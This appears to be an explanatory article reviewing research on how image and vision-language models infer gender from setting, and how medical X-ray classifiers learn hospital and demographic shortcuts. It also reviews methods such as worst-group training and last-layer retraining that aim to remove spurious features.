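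Barlas, Krahn and colleagues point out that companies rarely announce such changes in detail, so a developer who tests a tagger once may be using a quite different one a year later. Their retest used only plain portraits, and Rondina and colleagues didn't vary the background either, so neither audit can show whether Clarifai would still tag a quarter of the men in a dress shop as women.

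## What do captioning and vision-language models infer about people from occupation and setting?

The taggers in those audits returned separate words, but models that write captions or answer questions about a picture often have to choose between words like "man", "woman" and "person". Two papers from 2017 and 2018 shaped how researchers study what that choice depends on.

### Exaggerating the training data

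Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, tested a model that names the activity in a picture and the people and things involved. In the training pictures of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. On new pictures from the same collection, the model labelled only 16% of the cooks as men. (The paper's abstract gives the figures 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women's and men's shares in the training pictures and in the predictions.)

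They called this bias amplification. For each activity, they took the gender with the larger share in training and calculated

$$\text{amplification} = \text{share in predictions} - \text{share in training}$$

The average amplification was 5.0 percentage points for 212 activities and 3.6 points for 66 kinds of object in MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, but it tended to be larger where the training pictures were more skewed.

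A model can exaggerate a ratio by being as accurate as possible. Suppose 67% of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, and the model can identify the cook's gender in only half the pictures. In the other half, its most accurate strategy is to guess "woman" every time. It would then label 67% of the cooks as women in the first half and 100% in the second, or about 84% overall, which is what Zhao and colleagues observed. The match may be a coincidence, because the one-half figure is an assumption, but the example shows that ordinary training could produce an effect of this size.

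Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several flaws in the measure. It counts an object as linked to men if men appear in more than 50% of the pictures with that object, even though men's share of all the pictures in MS-COCO was about 71%. Ovens were therefore counted as linked to men, because men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens. When the model labelled too few people near ovens as men, the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

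The measure also mixes two kinds of error. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions, either because the model reported too many keyboards in pictures of men or because it labeled too many people near keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky scored the two errors separately and found only the second.

The model also answered "man" for 75.6% of the MS-COCO pictures, compared with a true figure of 71.2%. Adjusting the cut-off for "man" to match the true figure reduced the average amplification from 4.0 points to 0.1. Much of the original result for objects therefore came from the model answering "man" too often overall. That can't explain the cooking result, where the model answered "man" too rarely. An average near zero can also occur when amplification for some objects cancels out the reverse for others.

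Wang and Russakovsky found better evidence that models use the surroundings when they trained networks on MS-COCO pictures with the people either visible or covered. The networks relied more on objects to predict gender when the people were fully covered, and the resulting bias amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049 on the paper's improved measure.

### Training a captioner to look at the person

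In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tried to stop a captioning model from inferring gender from the setting. Human-written captions were part of the problem. More than half the words for people in the MS-COCO captions were gendered, and annotators sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender wasn't visible.

Their model, Equalizer, adds two penalties to the usual one for getting the caption wrong. The first applies when a grey patch covers the person. It is the difference between the probabilities the model gives to the two gendered words:

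$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}} = \left| P(\text{woman}) - P(\text{man}) \right|$$

This is zero only if the model finds the two words equally likely. The second penalty applies when the person is visible. If the human captions say "woman", it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{confident}} = \frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman}) + \epsilon}$$

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula for men swaps the two words. Because the penalty is a ratio, the model can still prefer a neutral word. Probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person" give a penalty of 0.4, and so do probabilities of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.65.

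With the new penalties, the share of captions with the wrong gender fell from 12.8% to 7.0%, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. Training on equal numbers of men and women without the penalties barely helped.

| Pictures and training | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary training | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| Women, Equalizer | 57% | 13% | 30% |
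| Men, ordinary training | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Men, Equalizer | 59% | 5% | 36% |

Nearly all of Equalizer's improvement was for women, with about half coming from correct gendered words and half from neutral ones. For men, it mainly replaced correct gendered words with neutral ones. This may be less of a loss than it appears, because some of the correct words may have been guesses based on the setting.

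Equalizer only partly learned to give "man" and "woman" similar probabilities when the person in the image was covered, and it still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman". In heatmaps for the word "man", the brightest point fell on the person 45% of the time, up from 34% with ordinary training. Because the covered area included clothing, the training did not discourage the model from writing "woman" for anyone in a dress.

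Fixing the gendered word also seems to have made the rest of the caption more stereotyped. Wang and Russakovsky give examples in which Equalizer correctly changed "man" to "woman" but added a red dress or a glass of wine that wasn't in the picture. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) measured this effect by blanking out the gendered words and training a program to guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption. Its score reflects how much easier this is with a model's captions than with human ones. Equalizer scored 11.8, the highest of nine models, compared with 7.2 for the same captioner without the new penalties.

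*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that this score can be inconsistent, depending on how the program encodes sentences. Changing the encoder changed the sign of the score for one of the nine models. But Equalizer came last with all three encoders that Hirota and colleagues tried, so the conclusion about it looks fairly safe.

Hirota and colleagues also covered both the person and the object most strongly linked to gender in the images. Captions from the most accurate of the nine captioners still retained about 60% of their above-chance gender information. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to the part of the model that produces language, though some of it could also come from the rest of the scene, which was still visible.

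### When nobody can tell

Many newer vision-language models write "a person" when a picture doesn't show gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested what happens when such a model has to choose a gender. They used an image generator to make over 800 pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with the face missing or hidden. A human annotator checked every picture and discarded any that showed the person's gender.

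Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were shown the pictures. When asked to describe what the person was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL almost always avoided mentioning gender. LLaVA sometimes did mention it, usually describing the person as male. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men.

The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer. The table compares the guesses with US labour statistics for some of the occupations.

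| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Qwen2-VL: "male" | Qwen2.5-VL: "male" | LLaVA: "male" | InternVL: "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
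| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Across all 15 occupations, the four models answered "male" for an average of between 76% and 88% of the pictures. The figure would have been about 42% if they had matched the labour statistics, and 40% if they had always chosen each occupation's majority gender.

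These models mostly default to "male", and the occupation only sometimes changes their answer, whereas the model in the cooking pictures exaggerated what its training data showed about the activity. The answers don't even follow the order of the statistics, since both Qwen models answered "female" more often for pilots than for cleaners or hairdressers.

The only answer these pictures support is that the person's gender can't be determined, but using the occupation's statistics would have made many of these guesses more accurate. If the hidden hairdressers had the same gender mix as real ones in the US, always answering "female" would be right 92% of the time. The models' answers would be right only about 11% to 18% of the time, assuming they were unrelated to each person's actual gender. Teaching a model to ignore the salon would therefore not fix this problem, and could make it worse.

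The labour statistics are not a neutral standard either. Wang and Russakovsky tested a text model that filled in missing pronouns and occupations. Its pronoun guesses exaggerated gender differences relative to an equal split, but not relative to US labour statistics. Like the vision-language models, it favoured "he" overall.

### Could the pictures or the question explain it?

An image generator produced the figures, so some hidden bodies might still have looked male. But generators tend to follow stereotypes. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that models prompted to draw workers drew men 93% of the time for male-dominated jobs, 68% for jobs without a strong stereotype and 22.5% for female-dominated jobs. If the generator in the newer study behaved similarly, any remaining cues in the hairdressers' bodies would have favoured "female".

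Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tested one model on real photographs and got similar results. This test used only ten photographs per condition, all of construction workers or nurses, with some doctors among the nurses. It didn't include hairdressers or babysitters, the occupations with the most surprising guesses.

The question also lists "male" first, which could inflate the male guesses if a model favours the first option. The order can't fully explain the results, because all four models mostly answered "female" for makeup artists. The results are good evidence of a male default in these small open models, but they don't show how the leading proprietary systems of late 2026 would answer.

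### Looking inside the models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models had linked a picture with women before answering "male". At each layer, the researchers translated the numbers representing each patch of the picture into the form the model uses for words. They then found the 20 closest words in a list with equal numbers of male terms, such as "father", and female terms, such as "mother". A patch's score is

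$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{female words} - \text{male words}}{20}$$

so 14 female words and 6 male ones give 0.4. They averaged the 5% of patches with the strongest scores.

The score was close to zero for scenes without people, and adding a man or a woman moved it in the expected direction. Colour also affected the score. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male association, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female association of nurses in blue. The researchers tried to change only the colour, so this is fairly direct evidence that an incidental feature affects the model's internal representation of a person.

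For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers but fell sharply near the last layer, and the models' pooled guesses were mostly male. No occupation in the study showed the opposite pattern, a male association followed by mostly female guesses. One Qwen model already showed a milder version of the late drop before it was trained to follow instructions.

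A score like this only measures closeness to certain words, and the model might not use that information. To test whether it does, the researchers removed a gender direction from the patches in a middle layer of Qwen2-VL. "Female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at 0% for firefighters. Adding a female direction could turn a "male" answer into "female", while adding a random direction of the same size did not. The percentages are rough because the removal test used only 20 pictures per occupation, but the model does seem to use some of this information.

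It is less clear whether the later layers suppress the female association, as the paper's title implies they do. The model produces its answer at a later position in the sequence, which can take information from the patches in the middle layers, so later changes to the patches may have little effect on the answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that the mechanism is unresolved and that they have not tested how much the scores depend on the method of translating patches into words.

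In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the gender in questions such as whether a picture showed a male or a female nurse, and measured how much each layer affected the answer. The layers that process language generally had the largest effects, whereas the study of hidden faces traced the late fall to the processing of pictures. The two results needn't conflict, because one experiment changed the question and the other examined the image patches. But when Zhao and colleagues intervened on six layers to reduce bias, a layer's measured effect only weakly predicted how much the bias changed (*r* = 0.33), so a layer that appears to carry gender information may be the wrong place to try to remove it.

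### Questions about real people

Many tests of gender bias rely on annotators who guess people's gender from photographs. Participants in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) instead reported their own pronouns, along with their ancestry. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave informed consent and were paid, and they can withdraw their pictures at any time without losing the payment.

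The researchers used FHIBE to test CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images to phrases, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about images. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". This fits the male default in a different way, with CLIP more often labeling a man simply as a person and a woman by her gender. It also often got the gender wrong for people whose hairstyle didn't match the stereotype, such as men with long hair.

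When asked for a person's occupation, BLIP-2 sometimes gave harmless answers such as "teacher", but it also answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief". These stereotyped answers varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry. When asked what crime someone had committed, although nothing in the pictures suggested a crime, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he".

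These comparisons involve different people in different places, so clothing or setting could explain some of the differences. The researchers tested the role of setting more directly by covering the person and having CLIP classify the scene as indoors or outdoors. Its accuracy rose for indoor scenes and fell for outdoor ones, especially for images of people of African ancestry. CLIP was apparently using the person to infer the setting, which is the reverse of inferring something about a person from their workplace.

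### Do explanations help?

In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) asked five open models to choose an occupation for each of 420 cropped faces, with and without explaining their choice. They instructed the models to pick one of 32 options, including "Homemaker", "Engineer" and "Criminal", despite the limited context.

Asking for reasons changed the answers slightly, but "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" still went more often to women, and "Criminal" and "Business Owner" to men. "Criminal" answers fell from 8 to 5 out of about 2,100, which could easily be chance. "Social Worker" became more concentrated among the groups that already received it most. The researchers had no record of anyone's real occupation, so they could measure how the answers differed between groups but not whether the answers were right.

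The explanations were also a poor guide to what had determined the answer. One model cited a smile as a reason both for calling a man an engineer and for calling a woman a homemaker. A turban appeared in one model's explanation for "Criminal" and in another's for "Homemaker". In the study of hidden faces, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and that the job is not specific to either gender, then answered "male".

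## What happens when a medical classifier reads the hospital instead of the disease?

A chest X-ray carries traces of the hospital it came from, because scanners differ, technicians position patients differently, and each hospital processes its images in its own way. A classifier can learn these traces if they predict the diagnosis in its training data. It may then do well in testing but miss disease at another hospital.

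### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

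They scored the networks by AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on their combined test set, far higher than on either hospital's test X-rays alone.

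A classifier could score well by recognizing the hospital because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Across the two collections, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. If you draw one X-ray of each kind at random, there is a 73% chance that the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one orders all these pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that this rule had an AUC of 0.861.

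Now suppose a classifier follows this rule for pairs from different hospitals, and is as accurate as the jointly trained network for pairs from the same hospital. Mount Sinai pairs make up 18.4% of the total and NIH pairs 6.8%, so its AUC would be

$$0.731 \times 1 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.068 \times 0.733 = 0.929$$

which is almost exactly the 0.931 that the network scored. The match doesn't prove that the network worked this way. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, so some of the pairs from different hospitals may have been easy for medical reasons.

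A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers built five collections that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each collection had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on the two hospitals combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
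| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on the combined test. Their scores on the Indiana data did not improve and seem to have fallen, though the size of the fall is uncertain because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, though this could be chance. Researchers disagree about what is wrong with such a network, but a hospital that bought it because of its 0.931 score would probably get something much less accurate.

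### How the network could tell the hospitals apart

A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray to show left and right. Cropping out the marker wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

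Training on a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients without error in 6,254 cases. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in the images only when they looked through them afterwards.

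Some of the gap between hospitals came from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used. A network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai was therefore partly learning how the software processed the hospital's reports.

Some shortcuts would work at every hospital and still be useless for diagnosis. Doctors treat pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a tube. A classifier that looks for the tube could score well anywhere by finding patients whom doctors have already treated. In an emergency department, it might miss patients who still need treatment. Zech and colleagues raise this as a possibility, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites later studies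 in which classifiers did use chest tubes as shortcuts, as well as surgeons' ink marks in pictures of skin.

### COVID-19 from journal figures

In the first months of the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a collection from 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also built a second collection in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

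Networks trained on either collection had AUCs of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collection. DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 when they tested the networks on the other collection, so the networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. The Spanish collection was little better than the first, perhaps because its negative X-rays came from one hospital and its positive ones from several, at different times.

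The drop remained even when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Without that restriction, the Spanish X-rays may have been harder to classify than those from journals, which tend to print clear examples. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients who tested positive may have had normal-looking lungs.

They then edited the X-rays. In one test they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Hardly any of 1,000 random patch swaps had as large an effect. For the positive patient the estimate fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker wasn't the network's only evidence. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be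 in the positive X-rays, raised the estimated odds more than 600-fold, although the probability stayed below 1%. These are single examples, but they confirm that the features highlighted in the heatmaps affected the output.

Testing at another hospital is the usual safeguard, and it exposed the problem here, but it can miss shortcuts that the hospitals share. In both collections, shoulder position differed between positive and negative patients, and networks could recognise a patient's sex. Part of the external score may therefore also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, but they didn't measure the share directly.

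Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers' main advice was for every hospital in a study to supply both positive and negative scans. Later work also supports paying attention to how datasets are assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. It tested only those two features, so the three datasets could contain other shortcuts.

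Accuracy at new hospitals remains a problem. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from October 2025, reports that when tested on outside data, models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear). Sensitivity (the share of ill people they detect) stayed above 85% in most of these tests. Shortcuts are only one possible cause of the drop in specificity, since patients and disease severity also differ between hospitals.

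### Beer, beans and knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed in 2024 how easily a network can produce an apparent medical discovery. Using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a US arthritis study, they trained networks to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans. Sandner (2025), in *AI in medicine*, reports accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans, both well above guessing.

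The researchers then looked for what else the networks could identify from a knee X-ray. According to Sandner, this included the patient's sex, age and ethnicity, the clinic, and when the X-ray machine was made. If beans are more popular in one clinic's area than another's, a network that recognises the clinic can predict better than chance whether a patient eats them.

Removing one clue at a time helped little. Hill says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a network prevented from using one clue would learn another it had previously ignored.

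The predictions had a statistical basis. If men drink more beer than women and a knee X-ray reveals sex, the X-ray is evidence about whether a patient drinks beer. It would be wrong to conclude that drinking beer visibly changes the knee. Probably nobody would believe that, but readers could mistake a similar result about a more plausible trait, such as future pain, for a finding about anatomy.

### Race in scans

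Sex and age visibly affect bones, but radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in an X-ray. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) nevertheless found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race. Standard networks, each trained on one of three collections of chest X-rays, identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, and with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on the other collections. So the hospital is probably not the main clue here, whereas it was for pneumonia.

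The researchers tested several other explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and disease labels alone predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest areas to remove information about bone density left the networks' AUC at 0.94 or higher. Covering any one-ninth of the X-ray made almost no difference. Networks still predicted race well from X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. These tests rule out each explanation on its own, but a combination of many weak clues could still account for the result.

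Banerjee and colleagues worry more about how a diagnostic classifier might use this ability than about the ability itself. If a classifier misdiagnosed Black patients because of their race, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice. Staff could notice by comparing error rates across racial groups, but only if someone had recorded patients' race and thought to check.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

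Banerjee and colleagues tested whether diagnostic classifiers pick up race. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The network's internal numbers therefore contained enough information to predict race, but this doesn't establish that the network used race in its diagnoses.

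Imagine a classifier with just two internal numbers, one that tracks signs of disease and one that tracks race:

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{disease signs} + b \times \text{race}$$

Anyone with access to the two numbers can recover the patient's race, whatever *b* is, but the classifier uses race only if *b* is not zero. Real networks have many more numbers, and one number may carry information about both disease and race, which makes the two kinds of information much harder to separate.

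A network can also encode information that training did not teach it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site where a brain scan was taken can be recovered from a network that has not yet been trained on brain scans. This is possible because the site is visible in the image, and an untrained network passes much of the image along. A fair test should therefore compare a trained network with an untrained one.

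The distinction matters more now that developers build many classifiers on the same foundation model, a large network trained once on a huge collection of images. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a test of 20 such models on tissue samples from 34 medical centres. Several grouped the samples more by centre than by biology. In another study it describes, researchers removed most of the hospital information from one model's output. This reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. Although the model had encoded the hospital strongly, the disease classifier needed little of that information to do well on the test.

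### Are models that encode more also less fair?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the disease, the training method and the patient attribute (age, sex, race, or sex and race together). For each model, they measured how well they could recover the attribute from it and how much more often it missed illness in one group than in another. This difference, which they called the fairness gap, reached 30 percentage points for age.

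Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that identify healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect pneumothorax. These correlations are better evidence that the models use the attribute than encoding alone, but they don't prove it. Training settings could affect both the encoding and the gap, and a disease may be harder to see in some patients.

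In Boston, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods designed to remove shortcuts nearly closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. But among models that identified healthy X-rays, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in how well the predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

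The improvement often disappeared when Yang and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the US, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but for five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Another model, trained in California, wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

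Choosing the model that encoded the least about patients gave better fairness at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. A developer can make this choice without data from the new hospital, but it doesn't guarantee better fairness at any particular hospital. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals keep checking a model's errors by group after they start using it. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests on outside data before approving such models.

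### When age or sex is medical evidence

Ignoring every patient attribute would sometimes make a classifier worse. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex directly affects risk. In such cases, they want a model's reliance on the attribute to match its real causal effect. Age can matter too. If a disease is ten times as common at 75 as at 25, the same faint shadow is more likely to indicate that disease in the older patient.

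Even then, how the attribute enters the diagnosis matters. A doctor usually knows the patient's age and sex and takes them into account. If the classifier's score already includes them and the doctor doesn't know this, the doctor may count them twice.

Race is harder to justify as evidence. Yang and colleagues point out that its effect on these diseases may be indirect, for instance through income, and may vary by place and over time. A link that a model learned in Boston could fail to hold in Hanoi. They leave it to the people who deploy the model to decide whether to use such proxies.

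Even the type of scanner can provide medical information. At Mount Sinai, a portable X-ray often meant that the patient was too ill to be moved, which is a real reason to suspect something serious, but one that the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knew.

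## Can reliance on incidental features be removed, and at what cost?

Methods for removing shortcuts had mixed results on chest X-rays. Most such methods need information that ordinary training doesn't. The developer may have to name the incidental feature, label the pictures that contain it, or supply pictures in which it doesn't match the label.

### Training on the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss. If *L* is the average loss within a group *g*, and the group has *n*<sub>g</sub> of the *n* training pictures, the aim is

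$$\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

A small group hardly affects this sum. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the largest group loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

One training procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, regardless of the group's size.

They tested this on Waterbirds, in which the water backgrounds are oceans and lakes and the land backgrounds are two kinds of forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the weight in the average loss. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water, which makes accuracy on the small groups easier to measure. To compute average accuracy, the researchers weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

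Changing the objective alone was not enough, because a large network can memorise every training picture. Every group's loss then falls close to zero, leaving the new objective almost nothing to improve. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on the celebrity photographs in CelebA.

The method worked much better when the researchers prevented memorisation by stopping training early or penalising large weights. Early stopping raised the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0% but lowered standard training's to 6.7%. Standard training minimises average loss, so a network that can't fit every picture fits the large groups and misclassifies the small ones.

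The researchers then tuned the settings for each method. They also tested a simpler alternative, which draws training pictures from each group equally often.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Worst-group training | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

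Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2 points on CelebA. Some loss is to be expected, because the background helps predict the label when the pictures have the same mix as the training set. Equal sampling gave most of the benefit on both tests.

Both methods need a group label for every training picture, but the labels don't have to be exact. In one CelebA experiment, researchers replaced the gender label with one for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four distracting attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

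### Retraining the last layer

A network can extract good information about a bird and still misclassify it because its last layer gives too much weight to background features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether this happens on the Waterbirds dataset.

When the backgrounds of the test pictures were replaced with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a bird classifier trained in the standard way rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a second classifier, trained the same way but on no pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A third, trained on equal numbers of matched and mismatched pictures, scored 94.7% on the grey backgrounds, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

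A possible remedy is to keep the classifier's earlier layers and train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% this way, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% and average accuracy fell by 4 points. Only the small set needs group labels, and the retraining takes minutes even for a large image collection.

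The method can't work if the earlier layers don't represent the core feature. The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds there. The researchers also tested networks without such pre-training, on pictures that paired a simple digit with a more complicated image, and could usually still recover the core feature. The main exception was when digits were paired with cars and trucks and the digit predicted the label perfectly.

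Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found a clearer case in which retraining only the last layer failed. Alavi trained a network from scratch to distinguish small photographs of cats and dogs, after adding a patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern that each matched the label 95% of the time. Retraining only the last layer, on pictures in which the added features no longer predicted the label, gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. The difference was much smaller with a pre-trained network and photographs of birds, where last-layer retraining gave 95.7% and full retraining gave 98.2%.

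Some kinds of reliance are also hard to change by retraining only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make a network trained on ImageNet classify objects by shape instead of surface texture. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the share of pictures with conflicting shape and texture that it classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training a whole network on the altered pictures raised that share to 81.4%, with an ImageNet accuracy of 60.3%.

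### When no training picture is mismatched

If every waterbird in a collection is on water, the developer can't assemble a balanced set for training the last layer. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, address this by making pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds before training the bird classifier.

Their method relies on a property of vision-language models such as CLIP. The list of numbers that CLIP produces for a picture is roughly the sum of a list for the object and a list for the background:

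$$z \approx v_{\text{object}} + v_{\text{background}}$$

The method has two stages:

1. Paste a cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds, run each picture through the model, and average the resulting lists. The bird's part stays the same, while the backgrounds average out to nearly the same list for every bird. The result is the bird's "anchor".
2. Train a copy of the model to produce a list close to the anchor whenever the same bird appears on a new random background.

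The developer then freezes the modified model and trains a simple classifier on its output. With a Waterbirds training set that had no mismatched pictures, worst-group accuracy was 91.8% for the modified CLIP and 92.7% for the modified SigLIP 2, a newer model. The same kind of classifier scored 24.5% on the original CLIP.

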